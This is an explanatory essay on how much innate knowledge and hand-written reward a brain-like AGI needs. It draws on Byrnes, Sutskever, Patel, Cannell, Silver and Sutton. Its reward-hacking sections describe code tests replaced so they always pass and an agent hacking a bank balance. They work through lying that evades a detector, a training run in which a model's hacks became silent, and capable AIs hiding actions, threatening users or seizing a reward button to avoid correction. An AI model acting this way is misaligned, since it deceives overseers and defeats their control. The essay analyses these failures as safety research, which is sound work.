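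This time the knowledge did transfer. The team retrained the network on photographs of house numbers, which took about 20 passes through the data from random weights but only one from weights already trained on CIFAR-10. Weights generated by the genome did just as well as the trained ones, although the genome was 92 times smaller. When the team transferred only the first layer, the network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes with generated weights and 4.8 with trained ones. When they transferred only the last two layers, the network learned more slowly than one that started from random weights. The early layers had apparently learned features common to many kinds of image, while the late ones had specialised in CIFAR-10 categories such as cats and aeroplanes.

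The method also worked with reinforcement learning. On the video game BeamRider, a network kept nearly all of its skill at about 3,500-fold compression. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for moving forward, tolerated less compression, and its main results used only 4.9-fold. Uncompressed networks often learned to hack the reward by tumbling on the cheetah's head or sliding along on its back, while compressed networks learned only ordinary running. When the researchers raised gravity by half, both kinds of network did badly at first, but the compressed ones recovered within several hundred attempts, while the uncompressed ones had to unlearn the tumbling and sliding. So the form of the starting weights affected what the networks learned from the same reward, though these results come from just a few training runs on one simulated body.

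The compressed CIFAR-10 networks started at a higher level but did not learn any faster. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) found the reverse. Networks with evolved starting structure performed no better than others at first, then learned about ten times as fast. An engineer who tested networks only before training could easily miss that kind of advantage.

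Some teams have compressed the wiring between groups of neurons. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, built a chain of identical modules that had to remember a stream of binary digits and report, for example, whether the latest one matched a digit from up to 40 steps earlier. With 80 neurons in each module, every new link needs 80 × 80 = 6,400 connections. A small network with layers of 16 neurons generated all the links, and its size hardly grew as the chain got longer. In chains of small modules, the generated wiring also withstood random damage better than wiring trained directly. Stöckl, Lang and Maass (2025) used a more biologically realistic model in *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation based on canonical cell type connectivity*. They gave networks of spiking neurons some innate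 control of movement by evolving only the probabilities that one type of cell connects to another nearby.

These methods still achieve far less compression than a brain would need. Alexei Koulakov, one of the researchers on the digit experiment, puts the required compression at about 400,000-fold in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*.

A more basic problem for engineers is that the genomic network gets its information from a large network already trained using labelled images or a game's score. It only compresses that knowledge, so it doesn't help anyone who lacks the data or the reward to train the large network. Engineers also don't need to fit anything into 750 megabytes, so compression would be worth the trouble only where it makes knowledge transfer better, as it did with the house numbers and the running cheetah.

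A network can even get a useful start without human data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues, who first trained a language model on patterns from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Each pattern followed a different hidden rule, which the model had to infer to predict what came next. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, and this preparation worked better than ten times as much web text. The training resembles the waves of activity that train an animal's visual cortex before its eyes open, since neither contains any facts about the world.

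### How much innate knowledge a learner needs

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, doubts that innate knowledge explains why people learn so well. He told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025) that evolution has probably given people a lot of innate knowledge for vision, hearing and movement, because their ancestors depended on these for hundreds of millions of years. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have done the same. If people also learn those quickly and reliably, he reasons, they probably have a better method of learning and not just a complicated set of inborn assumptions.

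Sutskever agreed that language models already beat the average person at mathematics and coding, but he was comparing how well people and machines learn rather than their final abilities. His argument rules out inborn knowledge of calculus, which nobody proposed, but it is weaker against more general inborn knowledge. For example, a mathematician might think about geometry using a sense of space that evolved long ago. Even so, knowledge general enough to help with both climbing trees and writing software would be hard to tell apart from a good learning algorithm.

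Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher who has debated these questions with Byrnes, argues that innate knowledge matters less the more an animal learns. He estimates that a human brain performs about 10²⁵ operations while learning, and a cat brain about 10²¹. With 10,000 times as much learning, a human has far more chance to overwrite the knowledge it was born with. Cannell also cites experiments in which animals lose their cortex. Rats can still move about fairly normally, while large primates depend on the cortex much more heavily.

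Byrnes agrees that the human cortex starts out without useful knowledge, but he objects to describing a newborn's abilities as a head start for the learning system. He imagines a robot with a learning program and separate firmware that takes over when the battery is low and drives the robot to the charger. The firmware is not prior knowledge inside the learner, and he thinks much of the brainstem works the same way. If so, an engineer could program useful reflexes separately instead of finding starting weights that contain them.

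Experiments with video games give some idea of how much prior knowledge helps, whether it is innate or learned. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink monster. They didn't tell players the aim. They then redrew the game so that familiar cues no longer helped, and had 120 people play each version.

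| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appeared as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects had misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space looked solid, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
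| Plain blocks sat among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues about objects were missing | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. People learn from other people that keys open doors, and a network could learn it from text. The most useful cues were more general. Players did worst when they couldn't see which things stood out from the background, and they also relied on similar-looking things behaving alike. Going to look at whatever stands out may not reflect knowledge, since a curiosity drive would produce the same behaviour.

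Dubey and colleagues also tried a reinforcement-learning program with a curiosity reward on a simpler game. The program needed about 4 million actions to finish, whether or not the pictures were meaningful. People needed about 3,000 actions when the pictures were meaningful and 6,500 when they weren't. The 3,000 actions took people just under a minute, and at that pace the program's 4 million would take about 22 hours.

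That program is now old, and newer ones have closed much of the gap without human knowledge. The LessWrong post cites EfficientZero V2, a 2024 descendant of MuZero that learns to predict how a game will respond and plans with those predictions. Its mean and median scores on a standard set of Atari games beat the human benchmark after about two hours of play. It still did badly on games where rewards are rare and the player has to explore widely, which is where people benefit most from knowing about keys and doors. Byrnes objects that such programs make up for the short playing time by repeatedly going over the same experience, whereas a person replaying a memory isn't taking in anything new. But the extra computing may be worthwhile if the aim is to build a capable machine.

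### Learning to drive

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes used driving to illustrate the difference between brains and AI. A person can learn to drive with minimal instruction and about a week of practice, even though the human brain's design is 100,000 years older than the car. Teaching an AI to drive took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion.

His readers offered other explanations. One pointed out that a learner driver has spent more than a dozen years watching people drive, and that engineers have spent a century redesigning cars, signs and roads to suit human senses. Many early motorists, though experienced adults, drove in ways that would now make a self-driving team rewrite its software. Another reader listed pretraining (by evolution and by everyday life), road design and reward functions, and thought rewards mattered least. A blind person has normal rewards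 but can't safely learn to drive on today's roads. An immigrant who speaks no English has to learn English or Welsh before passing the British theory test. These examples show that a driver needs perception and a suitable environment. They are weak evidence of how much rewards contribute, because neither person lacks them.

Sutskever told Patel that a teenager learning to drive can improve without a teacher's score because she immediately senses how badly she is driving. He attributed this to a very robust value function, and suspected that emotions hard-wired by evolution shape it. He recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever was unsure whether pretraining could supply whatever the man had lost. However, the man is a single case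 recalled from memory, and a driver's sense that she is driving badly must draw heavily on what she has already learned about cars and roads.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of life. By 2026 Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles by themselves, and Tesla's customers had driven 10 billion with its supervised system. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla. A 16-year-old has been awake for roughly 93,000 hours. Tesla's total is about 3,600 times that, which is within Patel's range, while Waymo's is only about 70 times, not counting billions of simulated miles.

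One possible reason for the difference is size. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* calculates that the computer in a recent Tesla has room for at most 32 billion parameters, whereas a human brain has around 150 trillion synapses. Larger networks need less data to reach the same level. For language models, researchers have fitted this relationship with the formula

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

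where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and the other letters are constants. Making the network larger shrinks only the middle term. Patel calculates that for a language model with the usual balance of size and data, even an infinitely large network would need only about ten times less data, which could not close a gap of thousands. But a car's network is very small for the amount of data it gets. If driving follows a similar formula, its middle term is unusually large, and a bigger network might save much more than Patel's tenfold.

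Karpathy gave Patel a different reason why self-driving cars have taken so long. He took a perfect ride in a Waymo car around 2014, but a product has to work almost every time. Going from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%, and he thinks Tesla managed two or three such steps in his five years there. Some of Byrnes's 15 years therefore went into reliability rather than learning to drive. Patel suggested that much of the rest went into basic perception and common sense, which pretrained models now provide with little extra work. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this they provide.

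Byrnes has since accepted that 30 hours of practice and a company's entire driving data are not comparable. He says his claim is that nobody can take a general learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. He argues that anyone who could do this would have done so, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The post's author replied that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, trained on about two years of varied driving, would have about a 60% chance of driving as well as a person. That version would need over a thousand times more memory than Tesla's cars carry.

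They both think some ideas for learning algorithms are still missing, and doubt that rewards explain most of the difference in speed. So although Byrnes uses the example in an essay about reward functions, it is mostly evidence about learning algorithms and experience, and engineers can at least supply the experience.

### Movement and touch

Human data contains the least information about movement, where evolution has probably given animals the most innate knowledge. A film of someone tying a shoelace shows where the fingers go, but not the commands to the muscles or the pressure of the lace, and written instructions contain even less. Sutskever said in 2025 that robots can become dexterous after a huge amount of training in simulation, but that a robot in the real world could not learn a new skill nearly as quickly as a person.

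Patel made a similar assessment in June 2026, when companies had collected millions of hours of demonstrations but robots still could not reliably do complex, open-ended tasks. The hardware is apparently not the main obstacle, since a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm or humanoid by remote control within hours. The person adapts a lifetime of experience handling objects to a body that evolution did not prepare humans to control.

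Film may be more useful if engineers add a small amount of data about actions. Dreamer 4, a 2025 program, learned from 2,500 hours of video to predict what happens in the game Minecraft. It could learn most of the effects of a player's actions when only 100 of those hours included a record of the keys and mouse movements. A robot could perhaps learn how objects fall and slide from ordinary film, then learn what its own motors do from a much smaller set of recordings. However, Minecraft has almost no friction or soft materials, and a robot's hands need a sense of touch that film cannot train.

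It is also unclear how much of this a machine needs to be intelligent. Byrnes and Patel note that people who are born blind, or who are deaf, are as intelligent as anyone else, and Byrnes says the same of deafblind people. General intelligence therefore doesn't require rich vision or hearing. But deafblind people still have touch and a body, so their example doesn't show that text alone would be enough.

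Even for movement, evolution may have relied partly on rewards. Newborn bats flap their arms and human babies don't, though flapping is equally useless to both at that age. Byrnes thinks babies have inborn drives to stand, walk and grasp, which get them to practise the right movements before they could know what those movements are for. Cannell thinks a more general drive, together with the shape of the limbs, is enough to explain why bats flap and babies don't.

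### Passing a language model's knowledge to a brain-like learner

Language models have already learned most of what people have written, but an engineer couldn't just copy that knowledge into a brain-like AGI. A network's weights are useful only in the architecture they were trained for, and Byrnes says that the cortex's circuits look nothing like the layers of a language model. The new system would have to learn the material again by its own methods, either by studying the same books and films or by asking a language model questions.

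Teaching a brain-like system from human data might not take long. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words before adulthood, while the largest language models train on tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens. If the system learned as efficiently as a person, about a gigabyte of well-chosen text could educate it. Sutskever describes a similar system, a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows little at first, then learns to be a programmer or a doctor.

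A brain-like AGI might not use what it learned the way a language model does. A language model trains by predicting the next word, and when it runs, its predictions become its output. If it has learned what a polite person would write next, it can write politely without any further reason to. Byrnes says brains have no true imitative learning of this kind. A brain-like AGI could read every book on medicine and predict exactly what a good doctor would do next, yet do something else because it expected more reward.

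A brain-like learner also chooses what to pay attention to. Developers choose a language model's training text, and the model has to predict every word of it, whereas a child who finds a book dull can stop reading. Unless engineers give the brain-like learner some curiosity or an interest in human speech, it may ignore most of the human data they provide.

The engineer might avoid that problem by training the predictive part of the system on selected film and text before switching on the rest. Dreamer 4 worked roughly like this. It learned how Minecraft behaves from recordings, then practised entirely inside its own predictions of the game until it could find diamonds. But its designers had to use labels in the recordings as rewards to get it to look for diamonds.

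## Writing a reward function by hand

Dreamer 4's designers could reward it for finding diamonds because the recordings were already labeled. Most events in the world are not labeled, so the engineer of a brain-like learner has to decide which events count as good or bad, and by how much. The most direct way is to write the rule by hand in ordinary code. Many reinforcement-learning researchers expect this to be a small part of building an AGI, and they can cite some impressive successes.

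### What simple rewards have achieved

AlphaZero's reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with nothing about openings, sacrifices or the value of a queen. The program still discovered strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play both games, using only that reward, the rules and games against itself.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence in general might arise in this way. One of their examples is a squirrel whose reward is food. To stay fed through the winter, it has to recognise good nuts, climb, remember where it buried them and keep rivals from finding out. Earning this simple reward takes all these abilities because the forest is complicated. They suggest that different rewards in different environments produced echolocation in bats, whale song, and tool use in chimpanzees.

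On this view, an engineer who only wants a machine to be intelligent hardly has to search for the right reward, since almost any reward that takes skill to earn in a rich environment would do. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) repeats the argument that pursuing a single signal effectively enough might produce broad ability.

Language models provide more recent evidence. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained its R1 model to reason by rewarding correct answers, and other developers now do much the same. The model attempts a maths problem or writes a piece of code, and a program checks the answer or runs tests. If the attempt passes, training makes every token in it more likely, as Patel put it in his interview with Marblestone. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, learned from a proof checker in a similar way. It started with about 100,000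 formal proofs written by people, generated 100 million more, and became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

In most of these cases, the learner had little chance to cheat. A chess program can change the board only by making legal moves, and a proof checker rejects any step that does not follow. A commenter on Byrnes's *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argued that this is a large part of why AlphaZero and similar programs succeeded. Tests of computer code are easier to cheat, for example by replacing the test with a line that always reports success. The language models had also already learned from human text, so they could produce some correct answers for the check to reward.

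Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the game-playing programs of the 2010s never moved from simulations, which have one precisely defined reward, to real problems, which have many rewards that seem ill-defined. They think engineers can now make that move, but writing the reward is no longer trivial outside simulations.

### The thousand-line estimate

An animal's reward function has to cover much more than winning a game, but it might still be short. Patel suggested to Marblestone that a reward in the programming language Python is "literally a line", and that a thousand such lines would take up very little of the genome. At 50 characters a line and one byte a character, they come to

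1,000 × 50 = 50,000 bytes, or 50 kilobytes.

This is less than 0.01% of the genome's 750 megabytes. Patel put the genome at 3 gigabytes, which would make the share even smaller.

Patel suggested that if much of people's advantage in learning lies in the reward function, this could explain how the genome passes that advantage on. The genome is too small to hold a trained network but has plenty of room for a reward function. Marblestone agreed that this might be a compact solution. He added that the tiny number of genes separating humans from chimpanzees has to account for differences in social instincts as well as in the cortex.

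Patel chose the thousand lines as an illustration rather than counting them. His estimate also leaves out the detectors that the lines would depend on, such as one that recognises spiders. If each line needed a separate detector as large as the genomic network that Shuvaev and colleagues used for handwritten digits, which has 1,973 parameters, each detector would take about 8 kilobytes at four bytes per parameter. A thousand would take about 8 megabytes, which is 160 times the size of the lines themselves but only about 1% of the genome. Real detectors may have to be larger, though many could share one visual system.

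So the compactness argument holds even with a fairly generous allowance for detectors. A human reward function could fit in the genome many times over, but an engineer still has to work out what that function contains.

### Why a short program can be hard to find

A 50-kilobyte file contains 400,000 bits, so there are 2^400,000 possible files of that length, a number with more than 120,000 digits. Cannell points out in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* that simpler solutions are exponentially easier to find, because each bit removed halves the number of candidates. He uses this to argue that evolution probably left most of the mind's contents to learning. But even a 500-byte reward function would have far too many possible versions to try them all.

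In practice, programmers usually start with code that partly works and improve it. This goes well when a small change in the code makes a small, predictable change in the result. Reward functions often lack this property, as swapping the signs in AlphaZero's reward shows.

The results are also hard to predict because the reward affects behavior through everything the agent learns. Byrnes cites people who refuse to try an addictive drug. Their inborn reward function would score the drug as very good, but they act on their learned value function, which scores the whole plan as bad. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that blocks the drug's effect, which in his terms means editing their own reward function. A programmer who had read only the reward code would have expected both groups to seek the drug's effect.

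Drives also interact, which makes them harder to tune. If a reward function had a thousand drives with ten possible strengths each, 10,000 trials would be enough to tune every drive separately, though each trial might mean training an agent from infancy. Testing every pair of drives together would take about 50 million trials, because there are about 500,000 pairs, each with 100 combinations of strengths.

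How long the search takes also depends on how many answers are acceptable. If any of a million ten-digit telephone numbers would do, a caller would need about 10,000 random calls on average. *Reward is enough* in effect argues that a great many reward functions lead to intelligence. Far fewer may lead to an intelligent machine that also does what its designer wants.

### The drives needed for competence

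In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes similarly sorts the possible contents of a Steering Subsystem into three categories. Category A contains whatever a system needs to become generally intelligent, Category B contains the rest of the normal human set, and Category C contains everything that no human or animal has.

Curiosity is his main candidate for Category A. A simple version rewards the learner for being surprised:

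reward = (what it predicted − what it observed)²

Rewards for exploring help when other rewards are rare. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring at all, and reinforcement-learning programs did very badly until researchers added rewards for exploring.

Byrnes doubts that curiosity alone would be enough, because nothing directs it at useful subjects. A curious machine might study the shapes of clouds forever, or ignore the physical world and simulate Rule 110, a very simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells that produces endlessly complicated patterns. Byrnes therefore suggests adding a drive to attend to people, language or technology. He cites evidence that the human brainstem directs a newborn's attention to faces and speech. His list also includes, more vaguely, signals that help set up the architecture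 of the learning parts.

Cannell makes a stronger case for general-purpose drives. In his debates with Byrnes, he argued that the real world does not hand out points as a video game does, and that rewarding the score alone barely works even in Atari games. He thinks that learning in a complex environment requires curiosity or something close to it, such as a drive for empowerment. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect its future:

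empowerment = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's action, S′ is the situation that follows, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one gives about the other. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions. When the results of actions are certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations the agent can reach. A squirrel that can jump to any of eight branches has log₂(8) = 3 bits of empowerment. In a box where every movement leaves it in the same place, it has log₂(1) = 0 bits.

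A reward for empowerment would encourage an agent to keep its options open and collect useful things without a separate rule for each. Cannell thinks this explains why children play and why people so quickly learn the value of money. He also thinks the desire for status comes mostly from this reward, and that people learn to avoid death because it ends all their options.

Byrnes and Cannell both expect the list of things an engineer must write by hand to be short, but they disagree about what belongs on it. Byrnes thinks an engineer could leave empowerment out of the reward function, since a curious agent would learn that power helps it find things out. He also thinks an inborn drive for status leads people to seek power, while Cannell thinks people seek status because they want power. Cannell doubts that a machine needs inborn detectors for faces and speech, which he suspects mattered more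 to ancestors with smaller brains and shorter lives.

Byrnes thinks a few attempts might be enough, partly because the list is short. Psychology and machine learning also have a substantial literature on curiosity, and a speech detector is easy to build with current tools. Errors in this category should be easy to notice, because a machine with the wrong kind of curiosity would fail to learn much. But Byrnes does not put much weight on the estimate, and says there may be items he hasn't thought of.

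Marblestone hypothesizes that the brain has many loss functions, switched on at different ages, which is a reason to expect a longer list. On his account, an infant spends its first years working up to detecting eye contact and communicating by language. If this kind of curriculum is why people learn quickly, dozens or hundreds of its signals might belong in Category A, and a machine with only curiosity and a speech detector would learn slowly or stall. No one has yet built a learner good enough to test this. Byrnes's estimate also assumes that researchers have already worked out how the cortex learns.

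### The rest of the human set, and drives that no animal has

Category B includes hunger, pain, disgust, awe and the fear of spiders, but Byrnes is mainly interested in the social drives. He argues that general intelligence does not depend on these drives, citing high-functioning sociopaths, people with autism, people with schizophrenia, and a woman known as SM, who has no amygdala and feels few negative social emotions.

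Byrnes and Cannell disagree about how much code the social drives would take. Cannell thinks evolution supplied a few basic emotions and learning produces the rest. For example, he explains revenge as ordinary planning by an angry person, and the sense of fairness as anger combined with an understanding of other people's minds. Byrnes suspects there are more separate circuits, including one for eye contact and perhaps two for slightly different kinds of disgust. But he allows that two or three circuits might explain most social behaviour, while another 500 add only minor details. If so, an engineer might need only a small part of Patel's thousand lines, but would first have to find out which part.

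Category C is much larger, because a programmer can reward anything a computer can measure. Byrnes mentions drives to predict stock prices, to invent a better solar cell and to do whatever a supervisor wants, though he says nobody knows how to write the last one. He expects developers to use such drives because they are the obvious choice. He would bet that a typical machine-learning researcher asked to build a money-making agent would include a bank balance in its reward function.

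### How a written reward goes wrong

The bank-balance reward is very easy to write. Each day's reward could be the change in the account:

reward today = balance today − balance yesterday

At first, an agent with this reward might earn money by finding customers or cutting costs. Now suppose it becomes able to borrow a million dollars for a year at 5% interest. The loan brings a reward of 1,000,000 on the day it arrives, and repaying it costs 1,050,000 a year later. With a daily discount factor γ of 0.999, a reward a year away counts for 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 0.69 of its value. The plan is therefore worth about

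1,000,000 − 0.69 × 1,050,000 = 275,500.

The agent gets a large reward for taking out a loan that loses the owner $50,000, because the reward function counts the bank balance but not debts. The programmer could fix this by subtracting debts from the balance. But the agent would get an even larger reward by hacking the bank's website and changing the balance, which subtracting debts wouldn't prevent.

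Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward as written while failing to do what its designer wanted. In the computer game *CoastRunners*, a boat that was supposed to race went round in circles because that earned more points. Programmers can usually deal with such behaviour by watching the agent, changing the reward and training it again. They could, for instance, reward the boat for passing markers along the course. Byrnes calls this cycle the usual agent debugging loop and expects it to work well for some time. He thinks it will fail once an agent can foresee that the programmers will step in and can plan around them.

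Some mistakes are hard to see even in a single line of code. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes compares a negative reward for lying with a negative reward for getting caught lying. In practice they are the same rule, because a program can penalise only the lies it detects, yet the first seems sensible and the second seems like a bad idea.

Suppose a lie gains the agent 2 points and the penalty for a detected lie is 10. If the detector catches half of all lies, a lie is worth 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −3 on average, so the agent does better by being honest. If the agent finds a way to lie that the detector catches only a tenth of the time, a lie is worth 2 − 0.1 × 10 = +1. The penalty therefore rewards the agent for lying less, but also for lying in ways that are harder to detect. Raising the penalty to 100 would make honesty better than the second kind of lie too, but the agent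 would still gain from any kind of lie that the detector caught less than 2% of the time.

Something similar happened at Google in a small training run unconnected with any released model. A penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly influencing the reasoning that the model wrote out before answering. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that the words the model used to discuss these shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the course of training, but the hacking itself did not decline. Features of the model's solutions that are typical of reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

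If those features are a fair measure of the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer exposed to the penalty, open discussion stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in discussion. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, which may happen anyway as a model gets better at finding shortcuts. These results also come from one small run.

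### Silver and Sutton's proposal

Silver and Sutton think that engineers can avoid many of these problems by taking rewards from measurable consequences and adjusting them as they go. They object to training an AI mainly on experts' opinions of its actions, because the AI then cannot discover strategies that the experts fail to appreciate. For example, an expert could judge a cake recipe by reading it, but a better reward would come from someone who had eaten the cake. Other possible signals include exam results, heart rates, crop yields, profits and carbon dioxide levels.

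Silver and Sutton do not expect one signal to be enough for an assistant that has to follow many different instructions. They sketch a neural network that turns a user's goal into a reward. If the user wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user's reports of satisfaction then train the network to choose a better combination. They describe this as optimisation at two levels, with the user's feedback as the goal at the top and the measured signals below it. Since most of the training uses the measurements, a small amount of human feedback could guide a great deal of learning.

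They also see a safety benefit in rewards that can change. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole Earth making them. Under their scheme, people would show concern long before that, and the reward would change in response. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other when someone exploits them. They admit that this does not guarantee perfect alignment. They add that experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow an AI that is improving itself.

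Byrnes replies by asking what would earn the highest score under each reward. An AI with the fitness reward could force its user to exercise endlessly, or attach the step counter to a paint shaker. An AI rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the AI could threaten the user into giving good feedback.

He also considers the two-level version, while noting that he may have misunderstood a brief description. He imagines a user with a "good" button and a "bad" button, whose presses set the weights on a hundred measurements:

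reward = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

Here each x is a measurement, such as the user's body mass index or a company's profits, and each w is its weight. Byrnes argues that every possible setting of the weights gives a reward that a very capable AI could exploit harmfully, and he calls the whole set of possible settings a "100-dimensional snake pit".

Byrnes's examples assume an AI that can threaten people and get away with it. With a weaker AI, Silver and Sutton's method could work well, since the user would notice the paint shaker and press the "bad" button. They mainly disagree about what happens as the AI becomes more capable. Silver and Sutton expect the user to correct the AI before it does serious damage. Byrnes expects that a capable AI would anticipate the correction and hide what it was doing, or prevent the user from pressing the button. Silver said in a podcast that he did not claim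 to have the answers and that getting this right would take an enormous amount of research.

A shorter time horizon might reduce the danger. An AI rewarded for improving someone's fitness over the next hour has little reason to seize control of anything. But Byrnes points out that it would also have no reason to make the long-term plans that Silver and Sutton want from their agents.

Sutton has objected more generally to this kind of worry, asking in a talk why people expect AIs to be terrible when those AIs don't exist yet. Byrnes answers that Silver and Sutton themselves predict what future AIs will be able to do by reasoning about the AIs' algorithms, and that people can reason about the AIs' motives in the same way.

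### LeCun's hardwired costs

Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a different kind of hand-written reward. His design includes an "intrinsic cost" module that measures the machine's discomfort, which the machine tries to keep low over the long run. The module is a reward function with the sign reversed. A separate part, the critic, learns from experience to predict future discomfort, much as a value function predicts future reward. The intrinsic cost itself stays fixed so that the machine's behaviour cannot drift.

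LeCun suggests lowering the cost for things such as a full battery, new experiences, contact with people and seeing joy in people nearby. The list mixes drives from Byrnes's Categories A and B. Battery charge is easy to measure, and researchers already know several ways to reward new experiences. Joy is harder because fixed code would have to detect it from signs like smiles or laughter, which a machine could cause without making anyone happier.

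Byrnes considers LeCun's analysis cursory and flawed, as he does Silver and Sutton's. His main complaint is that it leaves out the difficult part, how to write the cost function so that the machine cares about people. He still credits all three for proposing something, since he says most researchers in the field never get that far. Byrnes doesn't have a finished reward function either, though he thinks one probably exists.

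### Whether reward hacking would stop progress

The commenter who credited AlphaZero's success to games that are hard to cheat also questioned whether developers could build very capable agents without first solving reward hacking. If an AI that does research is rewarded for impressing people, it may learn to write papers that look good but are wrong. To get useful work out of it, its developers would have to learn how to specify what they really want, and they might use the same methods to make it safe.

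Byrnes replied that the developers could use a reward button. For instance, they could tell an agent to earn a billion dollars, and they would press the button only after the money had arrived and they had checked where it came from. They could judge the result without knowing how to achieve it, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. The method needs an agent that can learn from rare rewards, but he thinks any AGI would need that ability.

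The commenter objected that so much human checking would remove most of the benefit of automation, and that an agent that could earn a billion dollars could probably also seize the button. Byrnes answered that the agent would do all the work and the human would judge only the outcome, and that developers could keep the button secure for a while. But he thought the method would not work for research on AI safety, where people can find a wrong argument convincing for years. The commenter disagreed, arguing that in many fields checking a solution is much easier than finding one.

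If Byrnes is right, a crude reward could be enough to make a machine capable and profitable, but not enough to make it safe. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he links this problem to the fact that programmers write these reward functions in code. Code can only refer to things it has some way to detect, so a programmer can't simply write "be honest" as they could in English.

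## Making rewards respond to concepts the system has learned

A brain-like AGI that had learned from people would probably have a concept of honesty. If its programmer knew which part of the network represented that concept, a few lines of code could connect it to the reward. But the network forms its concepts during training, after the programmer has written the reward function, and may store them in a different place in each training run. A similar difficulty arose for natural selection with friendship and shame. Since people do feel ashamed, the human brain must have some way to overcome it.

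### Concepts without labels

Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, describes a person's knowledge as a huge collection of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". The genome can arrange for one area of cortex to handle sounds and another to handle images, but that doesn't sufficiently narrow the search for the entries that should trigger a reward. Someone who hears from Jun that Xiu finds them cute may react quite differently to hearing the same about Fang, yet the brain builds both thoughts from the same kinds of data. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, a term the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used for the question of how symbols connect to things in the world.

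In his interview with Patel, Marblestone imagined LeCun listening and complaining that Marblestone had described his theory badly. The thought would make Marblestone want to hide. The shame response is inborn, but nothing in the genome refers to LeCun or podcasts. Marblestone also recalled Sutskever telling Patel that he knew of no good theory of how evolution encodes high-level desires.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that evolution can't have directly made rewards respond to learned concepts. Researchers find it hard to locate a trained network's concept of a tree. A person's concept of death probably doesn't form in a predictable place either, so the genome can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. Turner infers that the genome can't hardcode many other human values and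 biases for the same reason.

This argument rules out giving the concept a fixed address, but the genome might still pick out a concept by example. If a baby's brain had even a crude inborn way to recognise a few trees, neurons that later became active at the same moments would probably have something to do with trees. Byrnes's theory relies on a similar method.

### How a Thought Assessor learns

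Byrnes uses a fear of spiders to explain how rewards can respond to learned concepts. The brainstem has a crude detector that responds to simple patterns of shape and movement, so it also responds to centipedes and misses a spider that sits still. When it responds, the person flinches, and neurons in the hypothalamus signal the flinch.

Another group of neurons, probably in the amygdala or nearby, learns to predict that signal a moment in advance. Byrnes calls such a predictor a Thought Assessor. Its inputs come from the cortex, so they can include anything the person is seeing, hearing or thinking about. Whenever the prediction is wrong, the connections from the active inputs change to reduce the error.

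In a toy version, the cortex has already learned to represent spiders, the basement and music, and each concept is either active (1) or inactive (0). The prediction is the sum of the weights of the active concepts. After each event, the learner computes

error = flinch − prediction

and adds half the error to the weight of every active concept. All the weights start at zero.

| Event | Flinch | Prediction | Error | Spider weight after | Basement weight after | Music weight after |
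|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spider runs across the basement while music plays | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Music plays in the basement, with no spider | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
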